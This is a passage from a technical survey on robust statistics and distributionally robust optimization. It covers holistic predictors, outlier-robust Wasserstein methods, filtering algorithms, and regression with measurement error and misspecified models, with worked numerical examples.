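| Protection against | No sampling error | Sampling error, adaptive adversary | Sampling error, oblivious adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither noise nor corruption | 0.80 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Noise | 1.30 | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| Corruption | 1.40 | 2.04 | 1.71 |
| Noise and corruption | 1.85 | 2.43 | 2.14 |

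Bennouna and colleagues prove in *Certified Robust Neural Networks* that the order never matters with noise alone, because the two combined sets then have the same worst average for every bounded loss.

Against an adaptive adversary, protection from sampling error adds 0.31 to the plain average and about twice as much, 0.58, to the joint estimate, which allows for false readings. The hidden 10s raise the standard deviation of the losses from 0.75 to 1.55, and sampling error grows with that standard deviation.

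This also means that adding the separate increases, the shortcut from the previous section, is no longer safe. For noise and corruption alone, it overestimated the total. Here the three increases are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.31, and adding them to 0.8 gives 2.21, which is below the 2.43 needed against an adaptive adversary.

The theory for oblivious adversaries is less complete. Bennouna and colleagues prove that the failure probability falls at rate r for each decision separately, and only as the record grows very long. They give no finite-sample bound or optimality result for this case. The adaptive guarantee doesn't automatically cover it, because the number of false readings varies by chance and would exceed ten in a hundred about 42% of the time. A forecaster relying on the adaptive guarantee would have to set α somewhat higher.

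### How many readings the guarantee needs

The constant in the guarantee depends on a safety margin δ. To cover noise of up to 0.5 and a corrupted fraction of up to 0.1, the forecaster has to run the predictor with ρ = 0.5 + δ and α = 0.1 + δ. For every n, the failure probability is then at most

e^(−rn + m log(4/δ)),

where m is the *covering number* of the data range, the smallest number of balls of radius δ that together cover it.

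For the gauge, a ball is an interval of length 2δ. With δ = 0.5, ten intervals cover the range from 0 to 10, and the constant is 10 × log 8 ≈ 20.8. With r = 0.05, the probability bound is above 1, and therefore uninformative, until n exceeds 20.8/0.05 ≈ 416. But this margin requires α = 0.6, which treats most of the readings as possibly false. Smaller margins give more useful estimates but require far more data. In the table below, each record has the same proportions as the original ten readings.

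| Margin δ | Settings ρ and α | Constant | Readings before the bound falls below 1 | Estimate at x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 and 0.6 | 20.8 | 416 | 5.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 and 0.2 | 184 | 3,689 | 3.13 |
| 0.01 | 0.51 and 0.11 | 2,996 | 59,915 | 2.51 |

With δ = 0.1, the bound falls quickly once n is large enough, so about 60 more readings bring it down from 100% to 5%. For the hundred readings in the running example, no margin gives a bound below 100%. The figure of 2.43 is therefore the value of the best predictor for long records, and it has no proven failure probability at this length. The actual probability may well be small, since the proof covers the worst possible truth and uses generous counts.

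Bennouna and colleagues emphasize that the bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters in the model. Many bounds in learning theory grow with the model's complexity, so they are weak for neural networks, which usually have far more weights than there are data points. The proof here shows only that the combined set contains the true distribution, so the bound holds however many models one compares on that set.

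However, the bound depends heavily on the data. A color photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose each lies between 0 and 1, and a shift is measured by its largest change to any of them. With δ = 0.1, five intervals cover the range of one number, so the covering number for the space of such photographs is 5^3072, or about 10^2147. The bound would be uninformative unless the number of training images exceeded that. Real photographs fill only a tiny part of this space, so a cover limited to them would be smaller, but using it would require knowing how much smaller.

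As an earlier section described, the guarantee for Wasserstein DRO improves more slowly with more data when the dimension is higher. The holistic predictor keeps the rate r in any dimension, and the dimension affects only the constant. This is an advantage in theory, but for images the constant is so large that the evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

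## Joint estimation that discounts outliers

For a hundred gauge readings, the holistic predictor's worst case assigns a probability of 21% to the value 10, which nobody observed. A statistician in Huber's tradition would do nearly the opposite, suspecting a lone 10 and giving it less weight even if it did appear in the record. The two approaches differ in this way even though both aim to protect against the same corrupted fraction and both have proofs behind them.

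### Where the disagreement comes from

For the gauge at x = 4, the total variation set with α = 0.1 contains distributions with average losses from 0.6 to 1.4. Replacing a reading of 4 with a 10 gives the highest loss, and replacing a 2 with a 4 gives the lowest. DRO chooses the decision that minimizes the highest average loss. An optimistic version minimizes the lowest instead, and Kuhn and colleagues note that it recovers many estimators from robust statistics. Given nine readings of 4 and one of 10, with squared error, the optimistic version replaces the 10 with another 4 and forecasts 4. The pessimistic version forecasts 5, as an earlier section showed.

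Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, distinguish DRO from robust statistics by whether the adversary acts before or after the decision. In DRO the adversary acts afterward, so the decision-maker prepares for the worst case by minimizing a maximum. In robust statistics the data is already corrupted when the statistician makes a decision. The statistician can try to undo the damage, which leads to minimizing a minimum.

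That describes how the two fields usually work, but timing can't be the whole explanation. The Lévy-Prokhorov predictor also deals with damage done before the decision, and no estimate below its own is safe. The optimistic estimate is 0.6, below even the plain average of 0.8, although the true loss may be 1.4. Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024) make a similar objection in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, calling the optimistic version the antithesis of a robust formulation because its only justification is that it resembles estimators already known to work.

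They attribute this to the two fields' different assumptions about the clean data. DRO usually allows the true distribution to be any distribution, so it has no basis for calling a reading an outlier. Requiring the true distribution to belong to a known family removes most of the extreme candidates from the ambiguity set.

Suppose, for example, that the clean values follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean, that up to a tenth of the record is false, and that the record is very long. If the record looks exactly like a normal distribution centered at 0, the true mean can be anywhere between about −0.25 and 0.25, because normal distributions in that range differ from the record by at most 0.1 in total variation. If instead a tenth of the record sits at 100 and the rest looks normal with center 0, the values at 100 account for all the false readings allowed. The rest must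 be genuine, so the true mean is exactly 0, and the worst case puts no weight on 100.

Chan and colleagues study families of this kind, in which only the location is unknown and the density is log-concave, a shape condition that the normal distribution meets. They prove that the restricted ambiguity set is never wider than a confidence interval based on Huber's 1964 estimator. The two can be equally wide in the worst case, but for some corruption levels and guarantees the restricted set is almost always narrower. They conclude that DRO is cautious because it leaves the clean distribution unrestricted, and that this caution isn't inherent to the method. Their theorems cover sampling error and a corrupted fraction of the data, but not noise in the other readings.

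Much weaker knowledge also helps. In the example of ten gauge readings with ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the forecaster might know only that the true values' average squared distance from 4 is at most 3. The nine shifted values can account for 22.25 of the permitted total squared distance of 30, which leaves 7.75 for the hidden value, so it can lie at most 2.78 from 4. The safe estimate at x = 4 falls from 1.85 to 1.53. It would still be 1.53 if the gauge had no upper limit, whereas the estimate without this restriction would be infinite.

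A forecaster who only wants low excess risk can tolerate a badly wrong estimate of the loss, unlike one who needs a safe upper bound on it. With nine readings of 4 and one of 10, trimming the 10 gives a forecast of 4 and an estimated loss of 0. If the 10 was genuine, the forecast's average squared error over all ten readings is 3.6.

### A transport distance that leaves out the outliers

A single outlier can greatly change the ordinary Wasserstein distance. If ten true values are all 4 and the record shows one of them as 104, the distance between the record and the truth is 10. That distance grows without limit as the false value moves farther from 4, however small the corrupted fraction. Nietert and colleagues therefore proposed an *outlier-robust* Wasserstein distance, which leaves out a share α of the probability and measures the average distance for the rest.

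With α = 0.1, the outlier-robust distance in this example is 0. For the truth with a loss of 1.85 on the gauge, it ignores the move from 4 to 10 and counts the nine moves of 0.5, which average 0.45 over the ten readings. The Lévy-Prokhorov set also exempts a share α, but it limits each remaining shift separately, while the outlier-robust distance limits only their average.

*Outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO*, which Nietert and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds the worst average loss among distributions within this distance ρ of the record. By itself, that set gives an infinite estimate for an unbounded loss, as the Lévy-Prokhorov set does. The method therefore adds a *moment constraint*, the assumption that the variance of the clean data, in suitable units, is at most 1 in every direction.

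This constraint is awkward to compute with. Variance is measured around the true mean, which nobody knows. The permitted distributions also don't form a convex set, since mixing two distributions with different means can push the variance above 1. The method gets around both problems as follows, for data points with m coordinates each:

1. Compute a rough center z₀ by taking a trimmed mean of each coordinate separately. With high probability, it lies within a distance of order √m + ρ from the true mean.
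2. Replace the variance limit by a limit σ² on the average squared distance from z₀, large enough to be sure of including the truth.
3. Let the adversary discard a share α of the record and shift the rest by ρ on average, as long as the result respects the limit σ².

The worst average loss is then the minimum over two prices λ₁ and λ₂, neither of them negative, of

λ₁σ² + λ₂ρ + CVaR of the priced loss,

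where the priced loss at a reading zᵢ is the maximum over z′ of ℓ(x, z′) − λ₁|z′ − z₀|² − λ₂|z′ − zᵢ|. The price λ₂ charges for movement, as in ordinary Wasserstein DRO, and λ₁ charges for distance from the center. CVaR appears because the adversary discards the readings that do the least harm. If the loss is the largest of finitely many concave functions, the whole problem becomes a finite convex program.

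Suppose there are nine readings of 4 and one of 104, with absolute error, α = 0.1, ρ = 0.5, z₀ = 4 and σ² = 1. Without the moment constraint, the adversary discards a 4, which leaves the 104 with a weight of one ninth, and the estimate at x = 4 is 11.1 + 0.5 = 11.6. With the constraint, the weight on the 104 must be less than 0.0001, because its squared distance from the center is 10,000. The estimate is then 0.51, nearly all of it from noise. The false reading's influence shrinks as it moves farther away. A worst-case method can therefore discount outliers if it includes a moment constraint.

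In this example, the nine remaining readings represent the truth. When false readings *replace* true ones, discarding them doesn't recover the lost values, so the radius must grow by an amount of order √(mα).

### How far the decision can fall short

The guarantee for this method concerns excess risk. Let S be the steepest slope of the loss for the best available decision, meaning the most that this loss can change per unit of change in the data. Nietert and colleagues prove that, if the clean data have variance at most 1 in every direction,

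excess risk ≤ constant × S × (ρ + √(mα)).

The argument has three steps. First, the true distribution lies in the ambiguity set, so the chosen decision's true loss is at most its estimated loss. Second, that estimate is no higher than the estimate for the best decision, because the method minimizes the estimate. Third, every distribution in the set is within a multiple of ρ + √(mα) of the true one in ordinary Wasserstein distance, so the estimate for the best decision exceeds its true loss by at most S times that distance, regardless of the slopes of the other decisions.

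The term √(mα) comes from the moment constraint. If the average squared distance from the center is at most about m, a share α of the probability can lie no farther out than about √(m/α). Moving that share there changes the mean by α × √(m/α), which is √(mα). With α = 0.1, the term is 1 for ten coordinates and 10 for a thousand. The best error for estimating a mean under the same assumption doesn't grow with the dimension.

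No method can remove the factor √m in general. For every slope S, there is a family of regression problems in which any method has excess risk of at least a constant times S(ρ + √(mα)) for some permitted truth. With lighter tails, the corruption term improves to roughly α√(m + log(1/α)), or about 0.35 for ten coordinates and α = 0.1.

When the best decision's loss depends on only k linear combinations of the coordinates, the dimension matters less and the corruption term becomes √(kα). In linear regression with a single output, the loss depends on the data only through the residual, so k = 1. However, the computable version needs a more accurate center, which filtering provides, and its proof covers only false readings added to the record, not ones that replaced true readings. Its noise term is also larger, √k × ρ.

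Li and colleagues object mainly to the method's dependence on dimension and to its behavior as ρ shrinks to zero, when it turns into a variant of CVaR, which puts all its weight on the readings with the highest losses. They conclude that the method doesn't withstand outliers in the training data and is better suited to clean training data followed by outliers among the new cases.

The second objection is correct for the formula without a moment constraint. With the constraint, a false point can keep its full weight if it lies within about √(m/α) of the mean, but loses nearly all of it much farther out. For m = 100 coordinates and α = 0.1, this boundary is at about 32, while a typical clean point lies about 10 from the mean. False points inside the boundary can still do a lot of damage, which the factor √m accounts for.

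### Cleaning the record before deciding

An alternative is to estimate the clean distribution first and then protect the decision. In their 2023 paper, Nietert and his coauthors tried this with ordinary filtering and found the resulting risk far from optimal. Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee made the approach work in *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions* (2024). They seek an estimate of the whole distribution whose projection onto any k directions is close, in Wasserstein distance, to the same projection of the true distribution. For k = 1 this is about as hard as estimating the mean, and for k = m it means recovering the full distribution.

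Their algorithm, W2Project, extends filtering from one direction to many:

1. Find all the directions in which the variance of the remaining points is well above the clean limit, and add up the excess.
2. If the total is no more than a multiple of α + ρ²/α, return the remaining points.
3. Otherwise, score each point by its squared distance from the mean, measured only along those directions.
4. Among the points with the highest scores, remove some at random, favoring higher scores, and start again.

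The term ρ²/α in the stopping rule accounts for noise. Without it, the filter could keep deleting good points just because noise has spread them out.

For clean data with variance at most 1 in every direction and a long enough record, the error is at most a constant times √(kα) + ρ, for every k at once. No method can achieve a better rate. A finite sample adds a term that shrinks like n^(−1/k), or n^(−1/2) for k = 1. The published algorithm has large constants. It starts to count excess variance at 2,500 times the clean limit and uses a multiple of ten billion in its stopping rule. The theorem therefore describes how the error grows with α, ρ and k, but gives little indication of its size on an actual data set.

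The cleaned distribution can then serve as the center of an ordinary Wasserstein ambiguity set. Let τ be an upper bound on the error for k directions. Nietert and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss over a set of radius τ is at least as high as the true loss for every decision whose loss depends on only k linear features. This holds even if the true distribution lies outside the set, as it may when it is much farther than τ from the cleaned distribution in the full space. The loss depends only on the projection onto those k features, and there the two distributions are close.

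The chosen decision's excess risk is at most 2Sτ. A decision-maker gets both a safe upper bound and low excess risk, provided the variance assumption is correct and τ bounds the error. This procedure also improves on the 2023 method because it needs no new optimization problem, its corruption term is √(kα) for every k, and its sampling error depends on k instead of m. The improvement in sampling error is new even for a record with no false readings.

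Xu, Chen and Huang (2026), in *Wasserstein Filtering*, object that earlier filters depend on knowing the scale of the clean data and on that data being equally spread in all directions. (W2Project needs only an upper limit on the variance, but better rates require equal spread.) They instead keep the subset of the data whose distribution is farthest from that of the full record. For nine readings of 4 and one of 104, deleting the 104 shifts the distribution by 10, while deleting a 4 shifts it by 1.1, so their method removes the 104.

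Finding the best subset exactly is computationally hard, so Xu and colleagues solve an approximate version. Their optimality proof assumes that each false point is either well separated from the clean data or barely distinguishable from it. They don't allow for noise in the other readings.

### A suspected barrier that wasn't there

For clean data known only to have bounded variance, the 2024 algorithm estimates the mean with the best possible error, of order √α + ρ. When the clean data have variance exactly 1 in every direction and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, efficient filters reach the smaller error α√log(1/α) if there is no noise. Nietert and colleagues couldn't match this with noise, and asked whether any efficient algorithm could, even for normal data. They wrote, "We suspect that there may be similar obstacles" to those known for clean data with unequal spread, where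 hardness results suggest that no efficient algorithm can achieve the better rate.

Pittas and Pensia showed within months that no such obstacle exists. Their theorem applies to any filter or other algorithm whose proof relies on stability, the condition that no large subset of the good points has an unusual mean or variance. If the clean points are stable with parameter δ, the existing algorithm has error of order δ + ρ when run with a constant multiple of δ + ρ in place of δ and otherwise unchanged. Some of these algorithms don't take δ as an input, so they need no change. The corrupted fraction must be below some small constant.

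For data with bounded variance, this again gives an error of √α + ρ. For data with tails no heavier than normal and equal spread, the error is α√log(1/α) + ρ. With α = ρ = 0.01, the error is about 0.11 in the first case and about 0.03 in the second, ignoring constants and sampling error. The same approach improves the estimate of the whole distribution and extends to principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance.

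The theorem is surprising because noise can make the full set of good points unstable, as the earlier example with two distant points showed. But a large subset of them stays stable, which is enough because the algorithm can treat the rest as corrupted.

If noise shifts the points by an average distance of ρ, at most a share α of them can have moved farther than ρ/α. If we set those points aside, every remaining shift is at most ρ/α and the average is still at most about ρ, so the average *squared* shift is at most about ρ/α × ρ = ρ²/α. Stability allows extra variance of δ²/α, so increasing δ by an amount of order ρ is enough to cover the noise. For example, with ρ = α = 0.1, at most a tenth of the points have moved farther than 1, and the rest have an average squared shift of at most about 0.1.

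Pittas and Pensia also allow a stronger kind of noise. They limit the average shift along each direction, but not the shift's total length. The difference is large in high dimensions. Suppose each data point has 10,000 coordinates, and a sensor adds independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each. Every point moves by a distance of about 10, but its average shift along any one direction is only 0.08. A guarantee based on directions rather than total length therefore reduces the error allowed in the mean from order 10 to order 0.08.

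Setting aside the points that moved farthest no longer works, because all of them have moved about equally far. For any single direction, one can still drop the points that shifted most along it, but which points to drop depends on the direction, and the proof requires one subset that works for all directions.

This can be viewed as a game in which a player assigns weights to the points and may ignore a share α of them, while an opponent picks a direction in which the weighted shifts have a large variance. If the opponent has to go first, the player ignores the worst points for that direction. By a minimax theorem, the order of moves makes no difference if the opponent may also choose mixtures of directions. The remaining step is to show that mixtures help the opponent by at most a constant factor. It follows that some weights work against every direction, and the subset can be extracted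 from them.

This result narrows the claim that methods built for one threat fail under another. Stability-based filters were designed only for false readings, but they also handle noise as well as any method could. The algorithms were already sound and lacked only a proof. The claim still holds for total variation DRO and for protection against noise alone, which fail as described earlier.

Even an optimal filter leaves an error of order ρ in the mean, so the engineer who sets load limits for beams would still need the inflated loss.

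### Regression and classification

Li and colleagues use a good estimate of a mean to fit models for linear regression and classification when a share α of the training data is false and the new cases shift by up to ρ on average. Their theory covers convex losses with a bounded slope, such as the absolute error in regression and the logistic loss in classification.

For these losses, the worst-case average loss over shifted inputs equals the average loss on the clean data plus the noise penalty, which here is ρ × the steepest slope of the loss × the size of the coefficients. The penalty doesn't depend on the data, so false readings can't affect it. The remaining task is to minimize the clean average loss plus this known penalty using only the corrupted data.

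An ordinary fitting algorithm repeatedly averages the inputs, each multiplied by a number that measures how the loss at that data point changes with the prediction. False inputs can dominate this average, so Li and colleagues replace it at every step with a robust mean of the multiplied inputs. The multipliers still come from the raw data, including the false points. This is safe because a false point's multiplier affects only its own term, which the robust mean already allows to be arbitrary. The genuine inputs are stable, and multiplying them by bounded numbers keeps them stable, even though the numbers change from step to step.

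The resulting decision's worst-case loss exceeds the best possible by at most on the order of √α times the product of the slope of the loss, the spread of the inputs and the size of the best coefficients. The bound has no factor of √m and assumes nothing about the outputs, but it requires somewhat more than m/α data points. In the earlier regression example, false inputs were multiplied by a large number C, and the error of Wasserstein DRO grew with C. This bound does not depend on C.

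The guarantee covers noise only in the new cases. The robust mean would probably tolerate noisy training inputs too, given the result of Pittas and Pensia. But the proof compares the algorithm with an ideal one that runs on clean data, and it requires the two to match on all but a small share of the data points. Noise in the training data would change every multiplier slightly, so that case would need a new argument.

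Other combinations of the two traditions have weaker support. A 2021 method called DORO assumes the best case when choosing which readings to discard and the worst case for how the rest might shift. Li and colleagues point out that its algorithm has no proven error bound or running time, so nobody knows whether one can find its ideal solution efficiently.

Recent work has also improved regression with false readings alone. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026) gives a fast algorithm for normally distributed inputs when both inputs and outputs may be false. It tolerates a corrupted fraction of order 1/κ, where κ measures how unequally the inputs are spread across directions. An earlier algorithm tolerated only a fraction of order 1/κ². Ignoring constants, this raises the limit from 1% to 10% of the data when κ = 10.

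## Regression when the inputs are mismeasured and the model is also wrong

So far, noise could be anything within a limit ρ, and the aim was a decision that holds up in the worst case. Statisticians who study *measurement error* usually assume that the errors are random draws from some distribution. Their aim is typically to learn how a response, such as blood pressure, depends on the true value of an input, such as potassium intake, when the data contain only an inexact reading of that input.

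X is the true input, W is the reading and N is the error. Under *classical error*, the reading scatters around the true input, so W = X + N, with N independent of X. Faulty instruments and self-reported incomes are common sources. Under *Berkson error*, the true input scatters around the reading, so X = W + N, with N independent of W. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* gives the example of a study that assigns a group-level value to every member of the group. A fixed drug dose is similar because patients absorb different amounts.

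### How input errors flatten a line

Suppose the true input X has mean 0 and variance 1, the response is 2X plus random noise, and classical error adds 0.25 to the variance of the readings. Least squares estimates the slope as the covariance of the reading and the response divided by the variance of the readings. The input error is unrelated to the response, so it leaves the covariance at 2, but it raises the variance from 1 to 1.25. The estimated slope is therefore 2/1.25 = 1.6.

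In general, measurement error shrinks the slope, multiplying it by the *attenuation factor*, which *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* defines as the true variance divided by the sum of the true variance and the error variance. Here the factor is 0.8. A larger sample doesn't help, because the estimate still converges to 1.6.

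This happens because a high reading is often high partly by chance. If everything is normally distributed, people with a reading of 1 have an average true value of 0.8, and so an average response of 1.6. Under Berkson error, people with a reading of 1 have an average true value of exactly 1, and least squares finds the correct slope of 2. But Berkson error does distort curves. If the response is X², Berkson error with variance 0.25 raises the average response at every reading by 0.25, and it makes a steep S-shaped curve look gentler than it is.

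The flattened line may be suitable if the only goal is prediction. Dellaporta and Damoulas (2023), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Berkson and Classical Measurement Error Models*, point out that measurement error may matter little if future readings come from the same source as the old ones. In the example, the best slope for predicting a response from a noisy reading is 1.6, not the true slope of 2. But if a clinic replaces the noisy instrument with an exact one, keeping the old slope adds 0.16 to the average squared error. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, describe the problem of such changes in measurement for clinical prediction models, whose users may follow a different measurement protocol or buy tests from a different manufacturer.

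### What a correction needs to know

Dividing 1.6 by 0.8 restores the true slope, but the analyst has to know the error variance to calculate the 0.8. If the variables are normally distributed, the analyst cannot estimate the error variance from the readings and responses, however many there are, because exact inputs with variance 1.25, a slope of 1.6 and somewhat noisier responses would produce the same joint distribution. An analyst who wrongly took the error variance to be 0.5 would compute a factor of 0.6 and a slope of 2.67.

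The missing information has to come from elsewhere, often from repeated measurements. Two readings of the same person share the true value but not the error, so their covariance estimates the variance of the true value. *Reflection on modern methods* explains how to plan a study that re-measures part of the sample, and warns that re-measuring too few people makes the correction imprecise. According to *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error*, the most common correction in nutrition research usually relies on repeated measurements.

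*Simulation-extrapolation* (SIMEX) instead starts from a known error variance. It adds more random error to the readings, records how the estimate changes, and extrapolates back to zero error. In the example, raising the error variance from 0.25 to 0.5 and then 0.75 lowers the slope from 1.6 to 1.33 and then 1.14, and the curve through these points reaches 2 at zero error variance. The starting value of 0.25 must be known because it determines how far back to extrapolate.

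*Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* notes that even an ideal correction, which removes the bias, makes the estimate more variable. Dividing the estimate by 0.8, for example, increases its standard error by a quarter.

Correcting for classical measurement error enlarges the coefficients, whereas worst-case protection, through the Lasso and similar penalties, shrinks them. *An integrated perspective of robustness in regression* (2024) calls some measurement-error methods "covariate-optimistic" because they shift the inputs to wherever the model fits best. One optimistic method is *total least squares*, which finds the line that requires the smallest squared shifts of inputs and responses together. Shrinking the coefficients is useful if someone may alter the next input, but it worsens the estimate of the true relationship, because measurement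 error has already flattened the slope.

### When no curve in the family is right

All of these corrections also assume that the analyst has chosen the right kind of curve. Under model misspecification, a fit converges to the closest member of the assumed family, and which member is closest depends on where the inputs lie. Suppose the truth is y = x² and the analyst fits a straight line by least squares. The slope is 1 if the inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and 3 if they are spread evenly from 1 to 2. The first line predicts 1.33 at x = 1.5, where the true value is 2.25, and more data from the first range would not reduce this error.

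The closest member also depends on the fitting criterion. In *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) compare fitting a model by a standard method, such as maximum likelihood, and then optimizing the decision, with choosing the model that leads to the smallest decision error. They prove that the second method has an advantage in the leading terms of the excess risk when the model is wrong, while the first can be better when the model is nearly right.

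Methods that tolerate outliers or a wrong model usually assume the inputs are accurate. A robust loss limits the influence of unusual responses, but it still fits responses to *readings*. The correct slope for that relationship is 1.6, so even an estimator immune to outliers would return the flattened slope. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) explicitly relies on accurate inputs. It lets an adversary falsify only responses, and its estimator draws extra information from data points with extreme inputs. Under classical error, the most extreme readings are on average the farthest from their true values.

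*Simulation-free extrapolation for misspecified models induced by categorizing an error-prone continuous covariate* (2025) handles both problems in the special case of studies that cut a mismeasured input into categories. In simulations based on an application to body mass index and obesity, its correction roughly halved the bias of the uncorrected estimates.

### Reconstructing the true inputs

*Total robustness in Bayesian Nonlinear Regression* (Chen, Dellaporta and colleagues, 2025) simultaneously addresses input error, a wrong regression model (including outliers among the responses), and a wrong assumption about the error distribution.

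A *Dirichlet process* is a probability distribution over distributions. Its center is the analyst's prior guess, and a number c controls how closely random draws resemble that guess. After m observations, the center becomes a mixture of the guess, with weight c/(c + m), and the observations, with the remaining weight. With c = 1 and m = 3, the guess has a quarter of the weight. Chen and colleagues set c to 0.0001 in their experiments, so the guess has almost no weight.

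*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) measures the distance between two distributions as the largest difference between a function's averages under each, over a chosen class of smooth functions. In practice, one computes it from a *kernel*, a similarity score that is 1 for identical points and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The squared MMD is the sum of the average similarities within each distribution, minus twice the average similarity between points from different distributions.

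Because similarity can't fall below 0, a distant outlier has limited influence. With a kernel of width 1, the earlier record of nine readings of 4 and a false 104 has an MMD of 0.14 from a record of ten fours, and this would be the same if the false reading were a million. The single value closest to the record by MMD is 4, although the record's mean is 14.

The method works as follows:

1. Choose a family of curves with unknown coefficients θ, and a working guess at the distributions of the input error and the response noise. Classical error also requires a guess at the distribution of the true inputs.
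2. For each data point, use this working model to simulate m plausible true inputs, given both the reading and the response. Chen and colleagues use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a standard simulation technique guided by gradients.
3. Pair the simulated inputs with the observed response, and use the pairs to update a Dirichlet process for the joint distribution of true input and response at that data point.
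4. Draw a random distribution from each updated process and average the draws over the data points. Then find the θ whose predicted joint distribution has the smallest MMD from this average.
5. Repeat step 4 a hundred times or more. The spread of the resulting θ values measures the uncertainty.

The response also helps estimate the true input. Suppose the response noise in the earlier example has variance 4. With a reading of 1 alone, the best guess for the true input is 0.8. If the response is 4, which by itself would suggest an input of 2, the best guess rises to 1.0.

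Dellaporta and Damoulas's earlier method, Robust-MEM, reconstructs each input from its reading alone, then pairs it with the response. This weakens the relationship between them. In the linear example, the reconstructed inputs have the correct variance of 1, but their covariance with the responses is only 1.6. A least-squares fit therefore gives a slope of 1.6, the same as with no correction, even when the assumed error distribution is exactly right. Simulating the inputs from the correct model with the response included gives the correct slope of 2. Under Berkson error, plain least squares finds the correct slope, but using the reconstructed inputs flattens it.

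Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a case in which every reading is 0 and the estimate can become arbitrarily inaccurate as the error grows. That case is less informative because any method would fail in it. Ignoring the response only doubles the variance of the best available estimate.

The earlier method can work better with a different loss. In a linear test with 100 data points, Dellaporta and Damoulas combined it with total least squares and deliberately assumed the wrong error variance. At the largest error level, the mean squared error of the slope was 0.011, compared with 0.15 for total least squares alone and 1.04 for ordinary least squares. Without input error, ordinary least squares was better, at 0.001 compared with 0.013.

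### What the theory guarantees

Chen and colleagues prove a *generalization bound*, which limits how much farther the fitted model can be from the true joint distribution, measured in MMD, than the best model in the family. The bound has three parts. The first comes from the random draws and shrinks as the sample grows. The second reflects errors in the prior guess and becomes negligible when c is much smaller than m. The third reflects errors in the simulated inputs and includes a term that vanishes only if the working model correctly describes the input error, the response and, for classical error, the distribution of true inputs.

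Unlike the corresponding bound for Robust-MEM, this bound has no term for the size of the input error itself. According to the theorem, large errors do no lasting harm as long as the working model describes them correctly.

When the working model is wrong, the bound can be too loose to be informative. In the simulations described below, the assumed standard deviation of the input error is 0.7 times the true one. The KL divergence between those two normal distributions is 0.16, which alone adds about 1.55 to the bound, even though the MMD between any two distributions cannot exceed 1.41 with the kernel that Chen and colleagues use. They also offer a sharper version of the KL term, but it depends on the unknown true distribution.

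A second theorem establishes *consistency*, meaning that the estimate converges to a fixed value as the sample grows. The theorem requires that the coefficients lie in a bounded set with a single best value in its interior, that the working model's estimate of θ converge, and that the simulated inputs change gradually with θ. If the working model is correct and the weight of the prior guess shrinks to zero, the estimate converges to the true θ.

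If the working model is wrong, the limit is the θ that best matches the *simulated* joint distribution, which may differ from the true one. This happens to the earlier analyst who took the error variance to be 0.5 instead of 0.25. With the other variances adjusted to match, the working model fits the readings and responses perfectly, so the simulated inputs are consistent with a slope of 2.67 and the final fit returns 2.67. No method could detect the mistake from those data. Since the method cannot always remove the damage from wrong assumptions, "total robustness" has to mean that it limits that damage.

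### Simulations and two real data sets

The simulations use an S-shaped curve, 300 data points and 100 repetitions. A tenth of the responses have noise nine times as large as the rest, and the working model is wrong about both noise levels. Chen and colleagues compare their method with Robust-MEM, nonlinear least squares, and the average θ from the working model's own simulation, which omits the MMD step.

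Their method had the lowest median error and the least variation once the standard deviation of the input error reached about 2. For small input errors, it performed about as well as Robust-MEM, which could do worse than the working model alone at the largest errors. In the classical case, the true inputs have a variance of 3, so an input error with a standard deviation of 2 has a variance a third larger than that of the inputs. The clear advantage therefore appears only when measurements are very poor.

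The first real data set consists of laser (LIDAR) measurements from air monitoring, with distance as the input. Chen and colleagues created Berkson error by grouping the distances into 20 bins and replacing each distance with its bin average. They then shifted between 5% and 25% of the responses upward by six standard deviations. The next table gives the error in the coefficients, relative to a fit with the true distances, and the error in predicting unshifted responses.

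| Share shifted | Coefficients: least squares | Coefficients: SIMEX | Coefficients: Chen and colleagues | Prediction: least squares | Prediction: SIMEX | Prediction: Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.034 | 0.085 | 0.014 | 0.0825 | 0.0839 | 0.0834 |
| 15% | 0.182 | 0.185 | 0.023 | 0.0963 | 0.0994 | 0.0920 |
| 25% | 0.440 | 1.299 | 0.210 | 0.1143 | 0.1546 | 0.0878 |

The new method recovers the coefficients best at every level, though least squares predicts slightly better at 5%. The comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from reconstructing the inputs, because neither competitor resists outliers. A fit that used MMD on the binned distances, with no reconstruction, would have separated the effect of reconstruction from that of resistance to outliers. Each row also uses only one contaminated data set.

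The second study uses records from 235 Belgian households in the 1850s to relate food spending to income. Nobody knows how inaccurate the reported incomes are, so Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis, on a logarithmic scale, for nine assumed ratios of error variance to true variance, from 0 to 0.8. Their fitted curves varied less across these ratios than SIMEX's did, with an overall deviation of 0.017 compared with 0.028. Their uncertainty bands widened as the assumed error grew, while the SIMEX bands stayed about the same width.

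They also refitted the curves to 100 random subsamples, each with 80% of the households. The income coefficient varied less with their method than with SIMEX for ratios up to 0.6. It varied slightly less with SIMEX at 0.7 (0.0276 against 0.0282) and clearly less at 0.8 (0.0279 against 0.0392).

This study can measure stability but not accuracy, because the true curve is unknown, and the two can conflict. Least squares ignores the assumed ratio, so its curve is the same at every ratio, but it is also flattened. In the linear example, a measured slope of 1.6 implies a true slope of 1.6 if the ratio is 0 and 2.88 if it is 0.8, so an accurate correction has to change with the ratio.

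### Random errors and adversaries

Unlike the holistic predictor, the method of Chen and colleagues returns coefficients and their uncertainty, with no upper bound on the out-of-sample loss.

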